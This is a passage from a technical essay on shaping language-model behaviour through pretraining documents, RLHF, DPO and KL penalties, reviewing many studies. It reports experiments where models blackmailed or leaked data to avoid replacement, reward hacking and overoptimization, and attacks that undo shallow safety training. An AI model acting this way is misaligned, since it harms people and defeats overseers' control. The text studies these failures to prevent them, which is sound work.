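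The same researchers then tested a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Their specification explains why fear of being shut down distorts judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They trained two models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification, and then on short conversations that followed it.

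| Model | Original rate of harmful actions | Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to this. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same result.

The advantage shrank as the researchers increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, conversations with written reasoning brought the rate close to zero with or without the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues ask for harder tests, because they can't tell whether the documents still help when every score is near zero. They also warn that the method may lose its advantage in models with a lot of reasoning training.

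When the specification was only a list of five rules, some models reinterpreted a safety rule as a justification for harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12 percent, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2 percent.

*Teaching Claude Why* applies similar ideas to Anthropic's own models. Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, with only generic chat training afterwards. The stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what it was thinking and why. This may be why fiction worked here and not for Tice and colleagues, but the models and tests were also different.

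Kutasov and colleagues found that demonstrations also work better when they include reasons. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do something unethical in situations much like those in the test. This reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such transcripts reduced it to about 1 percent.

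Conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma did equally well with 3 million tokens, 1/28 as many, and did better on a broader test of misbehavior. Almost all of the benefit depended on one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

### Adding a habit of checking

The added text doesn't have to describe an AI. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) insert short safety judgments into ordinary pretraining text. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier judges each one. After each segment they insert "Safe" or "Unsafe", and they follow "Unsafe" with the type of problem and a marker that ends the text. Post-training uses the same format. When the model generates text, it therefore regularly judges what it has just written and stops if the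 judgment is "Unsafe".

They first show why filtering might not be enough, using small models and an invented world of drugs and effects. The model may explain what a drug does but mustn't say which drug would cause a given harm. Removing every statement that named the drug for a given harm didn't prevent the model from working it out from statements about what each drug does. The filtered model gave the forbidden answer 31 percent of the time when an attacker wrote the opening words of its reply, and 43 percent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 percent. With the judgments added, the rates were 8 percent and 2 percent respectively, and accuracy was 75 percent.

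Li, Tang and colleagues then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real text. The model that learned the judgments from the start recognized 91 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 percent for one that learned them only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. It also kept making these judgments for much longer when fine-tuned on harmful examples.

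This durability depends on the company keeping control of the model. In the fine-tuning tests, the company mixed about 30 of its own examples into the user's data and prompted the model to begin each reply with a judgment. Removing both measures raised the success rate of attacks from 7 to 80 percent after hostile fine-tuning, and from 0 to 21 percent after harmless fine-tuning. So the method offers little protection for a model whose weights are public.

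### Why the results differ

Later training probably explains much of the disagreement about documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied its effect in a fictional shipping world, with models of up to 110 billion parameters. A dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice.

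When the two conflicted, this model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew, the rate fell to 13 percent.

Unlike the conversations about cheese, these 164 examples favor one explanation. If each example raised the odds of the profit motive over the charter by only 10 percent, all 164 would multiply those odds by about 6 million. Trained models aren't perfect Bayesian reasoners, but this calculation makes the result less surprising. A developer who adds documents about honest assistants therefore also has to check the SFT data for flattery, because a small share of flattering answers may undo the documents' effect.

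Even when all the demonstrations agree with the documents, a model may not reliably follow clauses it knows only from the documents. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses and tested models on the other two, which appeared only in the documents. Adding the documents raised the rate at which the largest model followed those two clauses from 19 to 53 percent, and a smaller model's rate from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions. Some of the apparent learning from principles may therefore be learning from the examples in the documents.

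Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In one model, charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34 points with supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 with reinforcement learning on the same task and no written reasoning. In theory, two motives that earn the same reward should keep the odds they had in the prior. Possibly they didn't because comparing prices is easier than applying the charter's seven clauses, so attempts based on price earned the reward more often. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

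Anthropic's models kept their advantage during reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. The two results are compatible if the documents' effect lasts when later training rewards the conduct they describe and fades when it neither rewards nor penalizes that conduct.

How closely the test resembles the training documents also matters, and OpenAI's results show this most clearly. The resemblance is harder to judge for the other tests. The email agent's task looks nothing like an essay about a specification, but Li, Wichers and colleagues' specification dealt with self-preservation, which is what the test provokes. Anthropic's constitution doesn't mention the blackmail scenario, so the blackmail result is better evidence of broad generalization.

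Nobody has settled how much the type of document matters. OpenAI tested only stories and reports about AIs choosing between two actions, and would like to see alternatives such as documents about a specification. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a set of traits and tested it in four unfamiliar settings, including long conversations with a delusional user. The documents helped in most settings, while demonstrations helped in all four.

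Asking a model what it values is a poor way to find out whether the documents worked, because a model can know what good conduct is without practicing it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Baines and colleagues' model endorsed the charter in chat about equally often before and after the 164 examples changed its decisions.

### Whether models return to their pretraining habits

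One argument for changing the prior is that models tend to revert to it. Ji and colleagues made this claim in 2025, and Tice and colleagues cite it as a motivation for their work. As Li, Tang and colleagues summarize it, the theory treats training as a kind of compression, in which further fine-tuning does more damage to what a model learned from a small dataset than to what it learned from a large one. Safety training uses far less data than pretraining, so later fine-tuning should weaken its effects first and leave the model closer to its pretrained behavior.

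Anthropic makes a related but weaker claim. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model worked as an agent, an unfamiliar setting, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Adding stories about good conduct also improved its behavior without any change to later training. But this is evidence that pretraining shapes a model's behavior in situations its safety training didn't cover, not that a model undoes the safety training it has had.

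Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested durability more directly. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the first copy scored 77 percent and the second 40, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the first learned from 27 times as many relevant tokens. After 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning, both scored about 52 percent.

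This fits the theory but doesn't help the case for midtraining, because a few million tokens of documents are also a small dataset, so their effect should wear away too. However, size doesn't seem to be the only factor. The effect of Tice and colleagues' final 500 million tokens of documents lasted about as well as that of the 5.5 billion they spread over the whole of training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may matter, since they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues added them to base models. Google DeepMind's difficulties with post-trained models also support this explanation.

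The shipping experiment, in which 164 examples had more effect than millions of tokens of documents, doesn't settle whether the theory is right, because the theory is about what happens after further training. Baines and colleagues didn't check whether the charter would regain its influence if they went on to train the model on something unrelated. A developer can check this for any model by fine-tuning a copy on ordinary conversations and repeating the tests. If the good conduct fades, later training needs to reinforce it, for example with more demonstrations or a reward for the same conduct.

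## Optimizing the final policy with a KL penalty

KL-regularized RLHF, the last of the methods, applies a reward to the model's current behavior, regardless of which data taught it that behavior. Its success depends on how well the reward reflects what people want and how sensible the prior is in situations where the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it.

### The procedure

Training starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues describe the standard version:

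1. Sample two responses to each prompt and ask a person which is better.
2. Fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the one that predicts the next token.
3. Freeze a copy of the supervised model as the reference policy.
4. Sample responses to a batch of prompts from the policy in training.
5. Score each response with the reward model and subtract a charge for drift.
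6. Update the policy to make responses that scored better than expected more probable, and return to step 4.

In step 1, the most informative comparisons are between clearly different responses where it is hard to predict which one people will prefer. If everyone prefers the same response, another judgment adds almost no information.

Step 2 uses the Bradley-Terry model, the formula from earlier in which a reward lead of 1 wins 73 percent of comparisons. The loss for one comparison is

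−ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))]

Suppose an annotator prefers a reply that corrects the student to one that flatters her. If the reward model scores the correction higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the flattery higher by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the correction's score relative to the flattery's. Training a reward model takes a fair amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models of every size tested were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

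The score in step 5 for a sampled response y is

r(y) − β × ln [policy(y) / reference(y)]

Averaged over the policy's samples, the charges for drift equal β × KL(policy ‖ reference), so this is the RLHF objective.

Step 6 commonly uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains another network to predict the score and uses the predictions to identify responses that did better than expected. It also limits how much each update can change the policy, but only relative to the policy's previous version, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the prior. PPO takes a lot of computation because it has to generate new responses throughout training.

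### Direct preference optimization

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln [policy(y) / reference(y)] + β ln Z

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy, the reference and the human verdict:

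−ln σ(β ln [policy(preferred) / reference(preferred)] − β ln [policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The example with four replies shows that this works. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum raised the probability of the correct reply from 0.300 to 0.568 and lowered that of the flattering one from 0.600 to 0.418. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.64 and −0.36, and they differ by 1, the true difference in reward. The policy therefore implies that people prefer the correct reply 73 percent of the time. If annotators do prefer it that often, no other policy has a lower average loss on this pair.

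The update gives each preference pair less weight as the policy learns to rank it correctly. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and dialogue in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The equivalence assumes that the comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model and that there are enough of them. Many datasets contain only one judgment per pair, in which case the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities widens, whatever β is. A developer using DPO on such data has to watch how long training runs as well as choose β. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions may be wrong.

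### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, because RLHF scores samples from the policy's current distribution. This is its main advantage over editing data. When Google DeepMind filtered out the visible examples of a habit, the model still showed it. If a policy gives in to mistaken users in 40 of 100 sampled conversations, a good reward model gives those 40 low scores, and training makes them less probable wherever the habit came from. If the policy then switches from agreeing outright to hedging, the next batch contains the hedging, and the reward model can give that a low score too.

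Ordinary DPO has only part of this advantage, because people compare the responses before training starts. In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of responses throughout training, and a judge, usually another model, picks the better response in each pair.

The advantage also has limits. The prompts must include the situations in which the model goes wrong, and the judge must recognize the mistake.

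### Overoptimization

Optimization also leads the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people because human judgments would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels and optimized policies against the smaller models. A policy's scores from both the large model and the small one rose at first, but then the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising.

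If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the large model's score followed the curve

gain = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, it peaks at a KL of 20 and is gone by 148. The curve is fairly flat near the top. Whatever a and b are, going to twice the best KL loses about 8 percent of the maximum gain, and stopping at half of it loses about 5 percent. A developer therefore doesn't have to find the peak exactly, at least as far as average quality is concerned.

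Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. The KL penalty only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would have, without raising quality at any given KL divergence. This result is a serious criticism of the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend heavily on their training settings. Even if it holds generally, a penalty that works like early stopping still limits the damage from over-optimizing the reward model.

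Overoptimization also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can begin to decline before the first pass through the training data is complete. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but helps less each time.

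The most recent measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). They trained policies with up to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using online DPO and judges with up to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the resulting stories.

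The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the judges that answered immediately trained policies with a higher peak rating. One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with the same judge model, but before that model had been trained to judge, had reached 542. In another test, an earlier version of a reasoning judge with 79 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82 percent accuracy.

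These ratings come from a model that answers immediately, and it may favor judges of the same kind. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the immediate judges in only 42, so it is uncertain which kind of judge is better. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is clearly not enough to choose between judges, and a developer facing that choice should train a small policy with each judge and compare the policies.

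### Choosing β and stopping

How far a policy can usefully drift depends on how much the reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for a simplified setting in which the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. With n comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

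√min(ln n, K)

The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 300,000 comparisons, ln n is 12.6. Ten times as many comparisons would raise ln n to 14.9 and increase the achievable gain by only 9 percent.

To test the rule, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 judgments from a much larger reward model. The predicted curve fitted the peak gains closely, though in several tests a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of several responses, so 12.6 is not a suitable KL limit for a training run.

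A developer has to try several values of β, and the best one can be surprisingly small. Raychev and colleagues tested values from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest gave the highest peak rating, 1,122 points compared with 357 for the largest. But the runs were short, so they don't show what such a weak penalty would allow in longer runs.

To decide when to stop training, the developer needs a measure of quality that isn't used in training. Preferably, people should compare responses to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. If the reward keeps rising but people no longer prefer the newer responses, the developer should go back to the checkpoint people liked best. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends safety tests and adversarial prompts, which can reveal failures too rare to affect an average.

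### Rare responses with hugely overstated rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the reward model's errors are harmless if those errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the reward model overstates the reward of a worthless response by M, where M is one million, and the prior produces this response with probability 1/M². That is once in a trillion responses, so nobody testing the prior would see it. Suppose a policy produces it with probability 1/√M, or once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the prior. The average measured reward rises by √M, which is 1,000. Raising a response's probability from q to α increases the KL divergence from the prior by roughly α ln(α/q), which here is 0.001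 × ln(10⁹), or about 0.02.

| M | Probability under the prior | Probability under the policy | Gain in measured reward | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.003 |

As the error grows, the gain rises and the KL penalty falls towards zero. If M is one million, β would have to be about 50,000 to make this policy unattractive, and at that setting the model would learn nothing from ordinary rewards. A strict limit on KL doesn't help either, because the policy stays very close to the prior. Its measured reward is enormous even though 999 of every 1,000 responses are no better than before.

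Filtering can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed enough and independent of true quality, keeping only responses above a very high reward threshold selects for errors, and the average quality of those responses is no better than the prior's.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A policy that starts from the prior would need about a trillion samples to produce the response in the middle row. Training could reach that response sooner through similar responses with smaller errors, so its rarity is only partial protection.

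Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and model-written responses with two open reward models, and the rewards looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They then searched for the highest-scoring sequences they could find. A policy that produced the best of these 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. The penalty would easily have prevented that in these models. But the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and later reward models may be different.

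Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that reducing β improves quality. Reducing β raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice. Responses that exploit a reward model may have features that people dislike.

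A simple remedy is to cap the reward. If no response can score more than 10 and typical rewards are near zero, then at β = 1 the optimal policy would give the response in the middle row only about once in 45 million times. But a cap can be a mistake when the true stakes are very uneven. For example, capped rewards give a trading system no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one.

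### Alternatives to the KL penalty

Another option is a penalty that grows faster than KL when the policy makes rare responses more likely. One example is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (policy − prior)² / prior over all responses. For the policy in the middle row, it is about one million, while the KL is 0.02. But it penalizes rare good responses just as severely as rare bad ones. Raising the probability of the excellent reply to the student from 0.1 to 50 percent gives a KL of 2.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 249.

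Developers can also keep the KL penalty and estimate the reward more conservatively. Aouad and colleagues cite work that reduces overoptimization by combining several reward models or by using pessimistic estimates of the reward. The strict Bayesian treatment does the opposite and favors responses of uncertain quality. Liu and colleagues describe versions of DPO from 2025 that guard against errors in the preference data, including one that optimizes for the worst case within a range of possible changes to the data.

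For agents, an alternative is to compare the situations two policies lead to instead of their individual actions. Kwa and colleagues point out that this version also fails when errors are heavy-tailed if the distance is measured with KL.

### A weak anchor in unfamiliar situations

All these penalties rest on the assumption that staying near the prior is safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this is doubtful when the prior only predicts what people would do. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful predictor has little basis for ruling actions out, so it gives some probability to actions that no person it learned from would take. A policy can then take those actions often while its KL divergence from the prior stays modest.

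For example, suppose people never insult a customer but the prior gives insults a probability of 1 percent. KL(people ‖ prior) is only 0.01, so the prior imitates people very well by the standard that supervised training uses. A policy identical to the prior has zero KL divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy sometimes does something that people never do.

The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that imitates people, there is another that does the same until some new kind of event occurs and then maximizes reward. Until that event, both programs fit the data equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and a policy can switch to maximizing reward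 for a total KL of about 14 nats. More data of the familiar kind doesn't change this, because it only makes simple new events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly.

In their experiment, a policy played a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the prior. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, which is a poor measure of teaching. They had trouble with an ordinary KL penalty because either the policy found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never started learning. So they gave the policy a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

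With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because after several silences the prior also assigned high probability to silence, so continuing added almost none. With a budget of 10, the policy did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the unoptimized model above the policies with the larger budget in 89 percent of comparisons.

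A KL budget that looks small per token can therefore allow a complete change in behavior, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL over a conversation. They acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of their theory, since silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward. The experiment also used a raw pretrained model as its prior. A supervised fine-tuned reference policy should be a better guide in ordinary conversations, but its training data can't cover every new situation either.

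They propose a more pessimistic prior instead. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the trusted person. If three models give an action probabilities of 10, 5 and 0 percent, the prior gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, a policy within a given KL divergence of this prior is also within that KL divergence of the trusted person's policy.

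Nobody yet knows how to build such a prior for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a set of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this approximation where a mistake could be catastrophic. Their method would also prevent some useful behavior that people would never have thought of.

### An overconfident prior

A prior can also be overconfident in situations its training data didn't cover. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in simulated robots. Their priors predicted an average action and a variance around it. Away from the demonstrations, the variance shrank almost to zero even though the average was often wrong.

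The KL penalty then becomes very large. If the policy and prior have the same variance and their average actions differ by 0.5, the KL is 0.5² / (2 × variance), which is 12.5 for a variance of 0.01 and 125 for a variance of 0.001. Training slows or becomes unstable because the penalty pulls the policy strongly towards a bad action. Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem.

Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, they changed only the prior's variance and kept its average actions the same. The success rate was nearly 100 percent with the Gaussian process and at most 20 percent with the neural alternatives. With 15,000 data points, training took about four times as long on one task.

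Language models don't predict actions with a variance, so the numbers don't apply to them. The closest equivalent is a good response that the prior gives almost no probability. Adding examples of such responses to the supervised data would reduce the penalty.

### Loss of diversity

The KL penalty is also supposed to keep a model's responses varied, but it may fail to do so when β is small. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94 percent of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

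A judge that compares two stories at a time can't tell that hundreds of others start the same way, so only the penalty protects variety. That protection is weak at β = 0.02, the usual setting in their experiments. Suppose 1 percent of the prior's stories begin with a certain line. The optimal policy weights each story's prior probability by exp(reward/β), so a reward lead of 0.15 is enough for the line to open 94 percent of stories. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a story with that lead wins only 54 percent of comparisons.

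Losing variety matters little when a user wants a sum checked, but it matters when a writer asks for ten different story ideas. A higher β preserves more variety but lowers the reward, and GX-Chen and colleagues' adjustment to the reward can protect good but rare responses. The developer can easily check for lost variety by sampling many responses to the same prompt, since a test with one response per prompt would miss it.

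### Safety training and a response's first words

A less obvious drawback of scoring the model's own outputs is that training can mostly change the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found this in the Llama 2 and Gemma models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained versions at each position in a harmful response, and it was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal, which a pretrained model can already continue.

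Once a model reliably starts with a refusal, reinforcement learning teaches it little more. Its samples almost never include a response that starts badly, so it gets almost no training in how to recover from one. Supervised examples have the same gap, because people don't normally write a refusal that begins by complying. A model can therefore do well on ordinary safety tests even though training has hardly changed its behavior later in a response.

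Qi and colleagues partly fixed this by training a model on responses that start badly and then turn into a refusal, which the samples had lacked. This changed the model's behavior further into the response and made its safety training harder to circumvent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may already have had such training. A developer can check by measuring the KL divergence at each position, as Qi and colleagues did, rather than only the total.

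## Using preferences at both stages

A developer can also apply preferences at both stages, first changing the prior and then optimizing a policy that stays close to it. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the prior's behavior, good and bad, so a better prior makes the penalty less of a hindrance. The clearest example is from robotics, where Siegel and colleagues taught a robot arm to stack blocks using only recorded data.

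### A weighted prior for a robot arm

The recordings came from an arm practicing seven tasks in random order, from reaching for a green block to stacking it on a yellow one and moving away. Few of the attempts at stacking succeeded. The method trains a prior and a policy side by side, along with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the policy will earn if it takes action a in situation s. The prior maximizes the average over the recordings of

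f(R − V(s)) × ln prior(a | s)

R is the reward over a short stretch of recording starting with the action, plus the estimated value of the situation at its end. V(s) is the reward the current policy would get from s. f is 1 if R − V(s) is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so the prior imitates only actions that did at least as well as the current policy would. Nearly every action passes while the policy is poor, but as it improves, the prior narrows to the best stretches in the data. Siegel and colleagues also tried exponential weights, as in reward-weighted regression, and saw no significant difference.

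The policy then maximizes

average Q(s, a), subject to average KL(policy ‖ prior) ≤ ε

This limits drift instead of penalizing it, but the solution is still the prior times exp(Q/η), rescaled. The algorithm computes η, which plays the role of β, from the limit ε.

A plain prior, which imitates every recording equally, limits how much the policy can improve when the data are mixed. Suppose 10 percent of the recorded actions in some situation help with stacking and the rest belong to other tasks. Siegel and colleagues limited the policy's divergence from the prior to an ε of 0.1. If that limit applied to this situation alone, the policy could raise the share of helpful actions only to 26 percent. If a weighted prior drops eight of every nine unhelpful actions, helpful ones make up half of what remains, and the policy can reach 72 percent under the same limit. Siegel and colleagues argue that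 consistent behavior aimed at another goal does more damage than random noise because the prior learns to predict it.

The table gives average rewards per attempt in simulation.

| Task | Policy without a prior | Plain prior alone | Policy with plain prior | Weighted prior alone | Policy with weighted prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 178.3 | 172.9 | 178.3 | 180.8 | 182.3 |
| Lift | 121.4 | 122.5 | 144.2 | 144.9 | 147.1 |
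| Stack | 17.5 | 20.1 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 109.9 |
| Stack and move away | 0.2 | 3.5 | 53.5 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

The choice of prior hardly matters for reaching. On the hardest task, weighting the prior adds 44 points to the plain prior's score, optimizing the policy adds 50, and doing both adds 74. The gains overlap, but each method still helps when added to the other. The weighted prior relied on the policy's value estimates, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods, but a version that learned those values from the prior itself did about as well.

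A prior can also lower performance. On a simulated walking task, the same optimizer scored 892 without a prior, 843 with the weighted prior and 818 with the plain one.

On a real robot arm, the method relearned all seven tasks in less than 12 hours from about two weeks of recordings, while the original training had taken more than 200 hours. In simulation, Siegel and colleagues rescored the old recordings with new rewards, and the method also learned two tasks that the arm had never practiced. A developer whose preferences change could reuse data the same way, as long as the data contain the newly preferred behavior.

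### Later work on weighted priors

*Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* (2021) combines an exponentially weighted prior with a learned simulator of the robot's surroundings. The method averaged 77.5 on nine standard datasets, compared with 35.5 for an earlier method that used an unweighted prior and no simulator. The simulator probably accounts for part of this gap, since another method with a simulator but no behavior prior scored 72.9.

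On data produced by a single mediocre policy, the new method averaged 69 and the one with the unweighted prior averaged 53. The gap was much wider on data that mixed expert and mediocre behavior, where the averages were 105 and 38. This is what one would expect if an unweighted prior does the most harm on mixed data.

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, changed only how often each recording was used in training. They sampled recordings in proportion to the exponential of their total reward, and tested this with three existing algorithms on 62 datasets. Performance improved substantially on datasets with a few good recordings among many poor ones, and was no worse on the others.

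They also give a way to judge in advance whether weighting is worthwhile. The measure is the average, over all recordings, of the squared amount by which each one's reward exceeds the mean, counting below-average recordings as zero. If a share p of recordings earn 1 and the rest earn 0, this equals p(1 − p)², which is largest when a third of the recordings earn 1. If nearly all the recordings are equally good or equally bad, weighting can make little difference.

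### Using one reward twice

Siegel and colleagues use the same reward to choose what the prior imitates and to optimize the policy. With exponential weights, the two stages compound just as repeated rounds of weighting do. If the weighting uses β₁ and RLHF uses β₂, the exponents add, so the final policy is proportional to

prior(y) × exp(r(y) × (1/β₁ + 1/β₂))

This is the optimum for a single round of RLHF whose β satisfies 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. Using β = 1 at both stages has the same effect as using β = 0.5 once. In the example of the student with the wrong answer, the probability of the correct reply rises from 0.300 to 0.568 after weighting and to 0.772 after RLHF, while that of the flattering reply falls from 0.600 to 0.209. To match a single stage at β = 1, the developer would have to use β = 2 at each stage.

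In theory, using the same reward a second time leads to the same optimum as using it once with a smaller β, but in practice it can make that optimum easier to reach. Weighting raises the probability of the excellent reply from 0.001 to 0.005, so RLHF will sample it five times as often at the start.

The KL divergence reported during RLHF can mislead here because it is measured from the weighted prior, so it starts again from zero. In the example, the final policy has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the weighted prior but 0.56 from the original one. A developer who wants to measure the model's total change needs to keep a copy of the model from before the weighting.

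Using the same judge at both stages amplifies its mistakes as well as its correct preferences. Suppose the judge overrates the flattering reply by 1.5, enough to prefer it to the correct one. With β = 1 at both stages, the model flatters the student 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent in the original prior. If the second stage uses a judge without this fault, the figure is 54 percent.

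Two imperfect reward models can be better than one if they make different mistakes. When their errors are independent and equally large, adding their scores doubles the true difference in reward but increases the typical error by a factor of only 1.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that factor rises to 1.9, which removes most of the advantage. *StaQ* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, raises a similar doubt about whether KL regularization averages out errors from successive rounds of training, since those rounds often reuse the same network and overlapping data. Two reward models trained on the same annotators' choices will probably share the annotators' taste for flattery. Using different annotators, instructions or base models would make the second reward model a better check on the first.

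The risk was small for Siegel and colleagues because their rewards came from measured positions of the blocks and the arm, but nobody can measure helpfulness that way.

### When a cleaner prior is harder to steer

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an exception to the pattern so far, in which a better prior has always meant a better final policy. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0 to 25 percent of the total. They trained two models for each mixture, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

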